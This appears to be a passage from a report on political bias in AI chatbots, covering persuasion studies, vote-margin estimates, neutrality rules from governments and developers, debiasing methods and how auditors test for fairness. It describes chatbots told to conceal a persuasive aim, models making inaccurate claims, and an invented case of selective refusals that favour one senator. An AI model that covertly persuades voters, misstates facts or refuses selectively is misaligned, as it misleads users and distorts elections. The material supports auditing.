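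Much of the model's persuasive effect depended on facts and evidence. When the researchers told it not to use them, the shift towards Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. However, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to be truthful. An auditor can test for this by asking a model for the best case for each candidate and checking every claim. A candidate whose case contains more errors is getting worse help, and a supporter who repeats those errors may look dishonest.

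These numbers may not apply directly to ordinary chatbot use. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and they reported intentions, not votes. Felix Simon of Oxford University says in heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* that changed preferences do not automatically lead people to vote differently. Ordinary users also see news, advertisements and other people's arguments. And a chatbot that leans slightly while answering a question will surely persuade fewer people than one instructed to win them over.

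But a slight lean can still do harm even if nobody intended it. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions. Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) reports that this happened even when the summaries were accurate and the questions neutral. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants used a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without knowing which they had. These experiments are closer to everyday use, but they concern opinions and policies, not candidates.

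A hidden slant may persuade people more than an open one, because users cannot discount a slant they don't know about. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this in Britain in July 2026 with a chatbot that argued for a set position on a policy. Some participants saw a label stating that the text was AI-generated, and others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim. Revealing the aim made the chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found a similar effect when people were warned that a chatbot favoured the other party.

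Voters would also lose something if models avoided elections altogether. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used a nonpartisan chatbot reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters.

### A small shift in a close race

To estimate the effect on a result, let V be the number of votes, u the share of voters who ask a chatbot about the race, and s the net share of those voters who switch from one candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so

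change in margin = 2 × V × u × s

Estimates of u differ widely. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot in 2024 for information relevant to their choice. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites American surveys with results from 8% to 40% of adults, depending on the question. Nobody seems to have measured s for ordinary use, so the first two rows below are guesses. The third row is close to the American result for Harris. All three rows assume a million votes.

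| Share who ask (u) | Share who switch (s) | Votes that switch | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.1% | 80 | 160 votes (0.016 points) |
| 13% | 0.2% | 260 | 520 votes (0.052 points) |
| 40% | 2% | 8,000 | 16,000 votes (1.6 points) |

The last row is close to a worst case because it requires every user to have a conversation as persuasive as those in the experiment, always in favour of the same candidate and shortly before voting. If the chatbot instead persuades people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, the changes in margin are half as large.

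The effect in the middle row would almost never change the result of any one race. But the same few chatbots answer questions about every race, so their errors can all favour the same party. Suppose the margins in 40 races would otherwise be spread evenly from a one-point win for Party A to a one-point win for Party B. A shift of 0.052 points towards Party A would change the winner in 2.6% of them, or about one race.

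The direction of a chatbot's influence matters more than its size. Citing a partisan site to everyone pushes all users towards the same candidate, but memory pushes them towards the candidate they already prefer. If 52% of users support Halloway and 48% support Renn, the net effect of memory is only 4% of what it would be if every user were pushed the same way. Memory might still affect who turns out. In the American experiment, chatting with a model that favoured their candidate raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.4 to 2.6 points out of 100.

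### Governments that demand neutrality

Several governments want chatbots to be politically neutral, but they define neutrality differently. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts. These contracts must require suppliers to document their models and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. The order applies only to models the government buys, but companies generally sell versions of the same models to the public.

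Also in July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a conservative website's test of six chatbots. The website had asked them to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and three put Trump last. Bailey demanded internal documents and suggested that such answers might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had declined to rank anyone.

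European regulators have concentrated on voting advice. In October 2025, a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for it. The authority had tested four of them with the views of imaginary voters. Whatever those views were, one of the same two parties, the right-wing PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, came first in 56% of the answers. Some other parties hardly ever came first, even for voters who agreed with them. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) sets up a similar test with real people. It gives models the opinions of 6,022 Germans on taxes, immigration and climate change, along with how much they care about each, and compares the recommended party with the one they voted for in 2025. (A vote is an imperfect answer key, because people also vote for leaders they trust.)

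Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but this rule doesn't require them to disclose a slant. Brazil's electoral law appears to go further and prohibit chatbots from recommending candidates. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) summarises a study by the campaign group Ekō, which found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all recommended candidates.

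The case for such demands is that voters cannot protect themselves. A user sees one answer and cannot know what a supporter of the other candidate was told, or that what looks like a local newspaper is an advertisement. Companies have little reason to look for a slant that no customer complains about. A government is also entitled to ask that its staff's tools not favour a party.

The case against enforcing neutrality is that the enforcers are often among the people the model describes. A company that wants federal contracts, or wants to avoid an investigation, can reduce its risk by making its model describe current officeholders more favorably. An attorney general is unlikely to send a company a letter because its chatbot ranked one of the attorney general's allies too high. This danger exists whichever party governs. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the National Rifle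 Association, a gun-rights group, in its case against a New York regulator. The court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress views the officials dislike.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of demand. The Dutch authority compared the advice with the voters' own views, and its complaint covered one party on the right and one on the left. Bailey objected to one man's place in a ranking with no agreed answer, which is much harder to defend as consumer protection. The executive order falls between the two. Its principles apply to every side, but its examples of bias all come from one side, and it does not specify how an agency would measure neutrality.

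Auditors can check whether official pressure has changed a model. They can ask it the same questions every week about the officials in power and their main opponents, then see whether the difference in how it treats the two groups jumps after an inquiry or a new contract. If answers about both groups become more cautious, the company has probably applied a general rule. If only the answers about the officials become more favorable, and nothing in the news explains the change, pressure is a likely cause.

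## Reducing the difference and checking the result

The right remedy for a difference in treatment depends on its cause and on how people use the model. If a line in the system prompt makes a chatbot favour Ingrid Halloway over Tobias Renn, the operator can delete the line. If the search tool mostly returns pages from Halloway's supporters, the operator can change which pages it returns. A difference that comes from training is harder to fix, because most operators can't retrain the model. They can hide the name or have the model decline to judge. The developer can also retrain the model or write rules for it. All of these remedies have side effects, so the auditor has to test for those as well as for the original difference.

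### Hiding or replacing the name

A program can hide names by replacing each one with an invented name before sending the text to the model, then restoring the real names in the output. This works whatever caused the difference, because the model never receives the real names.

Elbouanani and colleagues tested the method in their 2025 audit, using the politicians they had invented as a control group. With fictional but plausible names, the labels became more consistent, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, from the researchers' own institute, CEA-List, reports that the method can halve political bias without affecting performance. That figure presumably refers to the inconsistency of the labels, since the gaps between political groups shrank by more than half.

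An operator may get a worse result with ordinary text, because the researchers had already removed sentences that revealed the person's identity. In a normal news article, a title, a place or a well-known quotation can still identify someone after the name is removed.

Some of the remaining inconsistency came from the invented names, which still suggested a gender and a country. An operator could avoid this by replacing every name with "Person A". Texts that differ only in the name would then be identical, so their labels could differ only by chance. The 2025 audit did not test this, and a model may label such unnatural text less accurately.

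Replacing names also removes context, so a model could no longer tell that praise for Marta Ilves's work on press freedom is probably sarcastic. Elbouanani and colleagues also warn that fixing one task does not guarantee neutrality in others.

The method fails when the question is about the person. "Who is Senator Renn?" becomes a question about a nonexistent person, and the model can only refuse or make something up. Fact-checking and voting advice have the same problem. An operator can partly avoid it by giving the model a file of court records and votes under the name "Person A" and asking for a biography based only on that file, but whoever chooses the documents then largely determines how Renn comes across.

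### Retraining on a simulated citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to discuss a public question and try to agree on an answer. Mazeika and colleagues simulated one and retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to share the simulated assembly's preferences.

They began with 12,746 forced choices. For each one, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, played six American citizens, with ages, occupations, incomes and other details from census data. Each citizen voted for option A or option B. If four of the six chose A, the target p for that question was 4/6, or 67%. Training then adjusted the small model to reduce

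loss = −p × ln P(A) − (1 − p) × ln P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The loss is smallest when P(A) equals p. If the assembly splits evenly but the model picks A 85% of the time, the loss is 1.03. At 50% it falls to its minimum of 0.69. A second term penalised changes in how the model processed ordinary text, to protect its other abilities.

On 2,550 questions not used in training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2% before training. On a plot of preferences about American policies, it also moved away from the cluster formed by most other models, which the researchers interpret as a reduction in political bias.

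It is less clear whose preferences the model learned. The researchers assigned each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans at random, so there were no independents, and party was unrelated to age, occupation or state. They also instructed Democrats not to assume far-left ideologies and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. They may have been trying to offset a lean in the model that played the citizens, but mirrored instructions could have produced a different assembly.

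In the published procedure, the citizens also never discuss anything, although discussion is much of the point of an assembly. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, cast all the votes, so if it is colder towards Renn whichever citizen it plays, retraining will pass that bias on. Six votes per question is also very few. If 60% of the population prefers A, six randomly chosen people will tie 28% of the time and choose B 18% of the time. These random errors partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but a bias in the voting model does not.

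There is little evidence that the effect extends to named people. The 12,746 questions came from 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 68 questions, and nearly every outcome in the test must also have appeared in training. The 90.6% result is therefore good evidence that the model learned the assembly's ranking of those outcomes, but much weaker evidence about how it ranks new ones. Mazeika and colleagues illustrate their aim with an exchange rate that changes from five Norwegian lives for one American life to one for one, but they report no new exchange rates for named individuals after retraining.

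The method trains a model to agree with public opinion, so even a perfect copy of an assembly would favour some people over others, as citizens do. A developer who wants a year of health to count the same for everyone could keep the training method but set the target to 50% whenever two people would receive the same benefit. The training would also need questions where there is a good reason to choose one person, such as a more serious illness, or the model might learn to ignore such reasons along with the names. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this would change the model's biographies.

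### Written rules

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. These documents can have more influence than a line in a system prompt. Anthropic, for example, uses its constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate training data. Anthropic says that publishing the constitution lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour. This helps auditors, who can check whether a difference in treatment breaks the developer's own rules.

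OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values on 29 October 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Objectivity is still one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume the user wants one just because it expects the user to like it. Under this rule, a stored memory that a user supports Renn is no reason to write more warmly about him.

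In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The old version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is therefore still a useful guide to the details, although the wording may have changed. Under that version, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, and argue for almost any side on request. For example, refusing to argue that Stalin was a good leader counts as a violation, and the model should instead write the argument and mention the millions of deaths his regime caused.

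*Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes the passage on politics in Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should give balanced information and "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals do with the public. The passage covers political questions in general and does not mention individuals.

| Rule | Nearest standard of fairness | What it implies for the senators |
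|---|---|---|
| Attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence (OpenAI, 2025) | Accuracy | Renn's conviction belongs in his biography, however popular he is |
| Argue for any side on request (OpenAI, 2025) | Parity | Equal effort on a speech in favour of either senator |
| Take a side only if the user explicitly asks (OpenAI, 2026) | None directly, but it rules out mirroring each user | Supporters of both senators get the same biographies |
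| Balanced information on political questions (Anthropic) | Parity or accuracy | Unclear whether the biographies should be equally warm or equally faithful to the record |
| No unsolicited political opinions (Anthropic) | Abstention, unless the user asks | A summary of Halloway's speech does not add that she would make a better president |

None of these rules requires a sentence to get the same label whoever it is about, so a developer who wants this should state that requirement separately.

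Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier to test, but a model with good judgement may do better where no rule applies. He also objects that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The older example about Stalin is also easy, since hardly anyone would leave out the deaths. It is harder to decide how prominently to mention one bribery conviction when a user asks for the best case for Renn.

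The rules also let other companies slant the model's answers. Under the 2025 text, a developer may tell the model to oppose affirmative action in its app, and OpenAI acknowledges there that users may not know about the instruction. A similar app could presumably favour a candidate. OpenAI defends following such instructions by arguing that if the model obeyed only those the company thought good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality". The 2025 text is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where other companies' customisations must not introduce biases that stop users from forming informed opinions.

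There is little evidence that written rules make models treat named people more equally. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Lehr and colleagues found that an instruction to be neutral barely reduced bias. An auditor can test each rule with paired prompts. To test the rule on arguing any side, the auditor could ask the model to make the best case for each of 50 politicians and count the refusals and warnings. If the model opens its defence of Renn with his conviction, it should do the same for other senators with similar convictions.

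### Declining to judge

A developer can also train a model to stop evaluating people. The 2025 Model Spec opposes this for controversial topics, and describes refusal as "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly supports the status quo. That description seems too strong for voting advice, where a refusal that covers every candidate is defensible, but it is a reasonable warning about broader refusals, which can easily favour one person.

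A rule that sounds neutral can affect people differently. For example, "Do not discuss politicians' crimes" removes the worst fact from Renn's biography but nothing from Halloway's.

A model can also refuse selectively. Suppose users make 100 requests about each senator, and without refusals the model would give 50 favourable and 50 critical answers about each. It refuses 40 of the 50 requests that would produce criticism of Halloway, but only 10 of the 50 that would produce criticism of Renn. Users therefore see 60 answers about Halloway, of which 50 (83%) are favourable, and 90 about Renn, of which 50 (56%) are favourable. An auditor who scored only the answers would conclude that the model writes about Halloway more favourably when it does answer, although the whole difference comes from its refusals.

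A model that withholds every evaluation treats people more equally, but it is much less useful. A student can't get help with an essay on whether Ilves was a good prime minister, and a voter with only twenty minutes has to read the senators' records unaided or rely on a campaign's website. People who already know the candidates lose the least. The model also withholds many evaluations that readers could check, such as which senator kept more election promises.

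A narrower refusal, in which the model declines to name a winner but still compares the records, does less damage.

### Showing that a difference is small enough

After a repair, the auditor tests the model again to check whether the difference is gone. If the test is too small, it can miss a difference that remains. Suppose Halloway's poem was the warmer one in 58% of pairs before the repair and in 54% of 100 new pairs afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 44% to 64%, so the result is compatible with an even split, but also with no change from 58%.

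An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The model passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than a limit the auditor set in advance. Suppose the auditor accepts a share within 3 percentage points of 50%. The usual method is to run two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a share below 47% and the other to rule out a share above 53%. The model passes both if the 90% confidence interval for the share lies entirely between those limits.

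If the observed split is exactly even, the interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of 50%, so the auditor needs

1.645 × √(0.25 / n) ≤ 0.03

n ≥ 0.25 × (1.645 / 0.03)² ≈ 752

or about 750 paired prompts. That is the bare minimum. With 752 pairs, a result only slightly away from 376 to 376 would fail, so even a perfectly fair model would usually fail by chance. To give a fair model an 80% chance of passing takes about 2,400 pairs. If the true share is 51%, which is well inside the limits, it takes about 3,900.

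Suppose the auditor collects 2,400 pairs and Halloway's poem is warmer in 1,224 of them, or 51%. The 90% interval runs from 49.3% to 52.7%, so the model passes. At 52%, the interval would reach 53.7% and the model would fail, even though 52% is within the limits.

The choice of 3 points is a judgement about harm, and the auditor should make it before seeing any results. Cutting the margin to a third of its size takes nine times as many pairs. A model can pass the equivalence test and still show a statistically significant preference for Halloway, as it would with 10,000 pairs and a share of 51.5%.

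Random errors by the judge model make an equivalence test easier to pass because they move the observed share towards 50%. With an error rate of 10%, a true share of 53% appears as 52.4%, so the auditor has to use a limit of 2.4 points instead of 3 and needs about 3,700 pairs instead of 2,400. Repeating requests also increases the number of pairs needed, from 2,400 to 3,840 if the auditor runs each request four times and the results have a correlation of 0.2.

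Testing more people increases the number of pairs needed for each comparison. A completely fair model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten separate comparisons has only about an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 4,300 pairs per comparison.

### Overcorrection, lost accuracy and later versions

A model can pass on the measure that the developer set out to fix and get worse on others. In this invented example, a developer has retrained a model to write equally warm poems about the two senators:

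| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Halloway's poem is warmer | 58% | 51% |
| Renn's biography mentions his conviction | 97% | 64% |
| News sentences labelled correctly | 84% | 83% |
| Requests refused (Halloway / Renn) | 2% / 2% | 2% / 9% |

The poems are now almost even. But over a third of the people who ask about Renn no longer learn about the bribe, and the model now refuses requests about him more often. The developer seems to have taught the model to avoid saying anything bad about Renn, which is a new difference in treatment.

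To catch this kind of overcorrection, the auditor needs questions with known answers as well as questions about tone. Elbouanani and colleagues plotted accuracy and inconsistency together for this reason. The auditor should also test the model on people the developer didn't use in the repair. If the developer trained on senators from Renn's party, for example, the party's mayors may now get warmer biographies than other mayors.

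Some of the questions should be new, because a developer can train a model, even by accident, on the questions used to find the problem. The sentences from *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* are a convenient fixed test, but they are public and could end up in training data. A private set with the same design guards against that.

The fixed questions are still necessary for comparing versions. With 2,400 pairs per version, a change of 3 points between versions is about two standard errors, so smaller changes will often go unnoticed. If ten successive releases each move half a point towards Halloway, no comparison of one release with the next will reveal the shift, but the total is 5 points. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with the first one that passed, not only with the one before it. The auditor should also retest after any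 change to the system prompt or the search tool, even if the model stays the same.

### How close to neutral a model can get

How close a model can get to neutral treatment depends on the standard used, and invariance is the easiest to meet. If an operator replaces every name with the same placeholder, and nothing else in the text identifies the person, the treatment is equal by design. When the model has to see the name, an auditor can still show that the name's effect on the model's labels is below a stated limit.

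Parity is achievable only for particular people and tasks, and only within a margin. An auditor can show that poems about Halloway and Renn are equally warm to within 3 points. Showing this for every pair among 100 senators would take nearly 12 million pairs of poems, so in practice an auditor compares groups or a sample, and some individual differences will go undetected.

A model can be close to accurate on facts that have a reliable record. For example, an auditor can check every claim it makes about a criminal conviction and put an upper limit on the rate of false claims. How much space the conviction deserves depends on a convention, such as Wikipedia's rule of due weight, which a model can follow consistently even if the convention isn't neutral.

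Polls limit how precisely we can check a model's agreement with public opinion. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so one such poll can't confirm that a model is less than 3 points off. Models may be off by much more, as they were for Kamala Harris's ratings in the study by Parikh and colleagues.

Abstention is technically easy because a developer can block nearly all requests to judge a politician. This treats politicians equally, though it may still affect them differently.

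A developer can therefore make a model neutral in a limited but useful sense by publishing a standard, a list of comparable people and a margin, and then showing that the model stays within the margin. Critics can still object to the standard. If Renn's supporters think a bribe from years ago doesn't belong in the first paragraph of his biography, testing the model with paired prompts can't prove them wrong.
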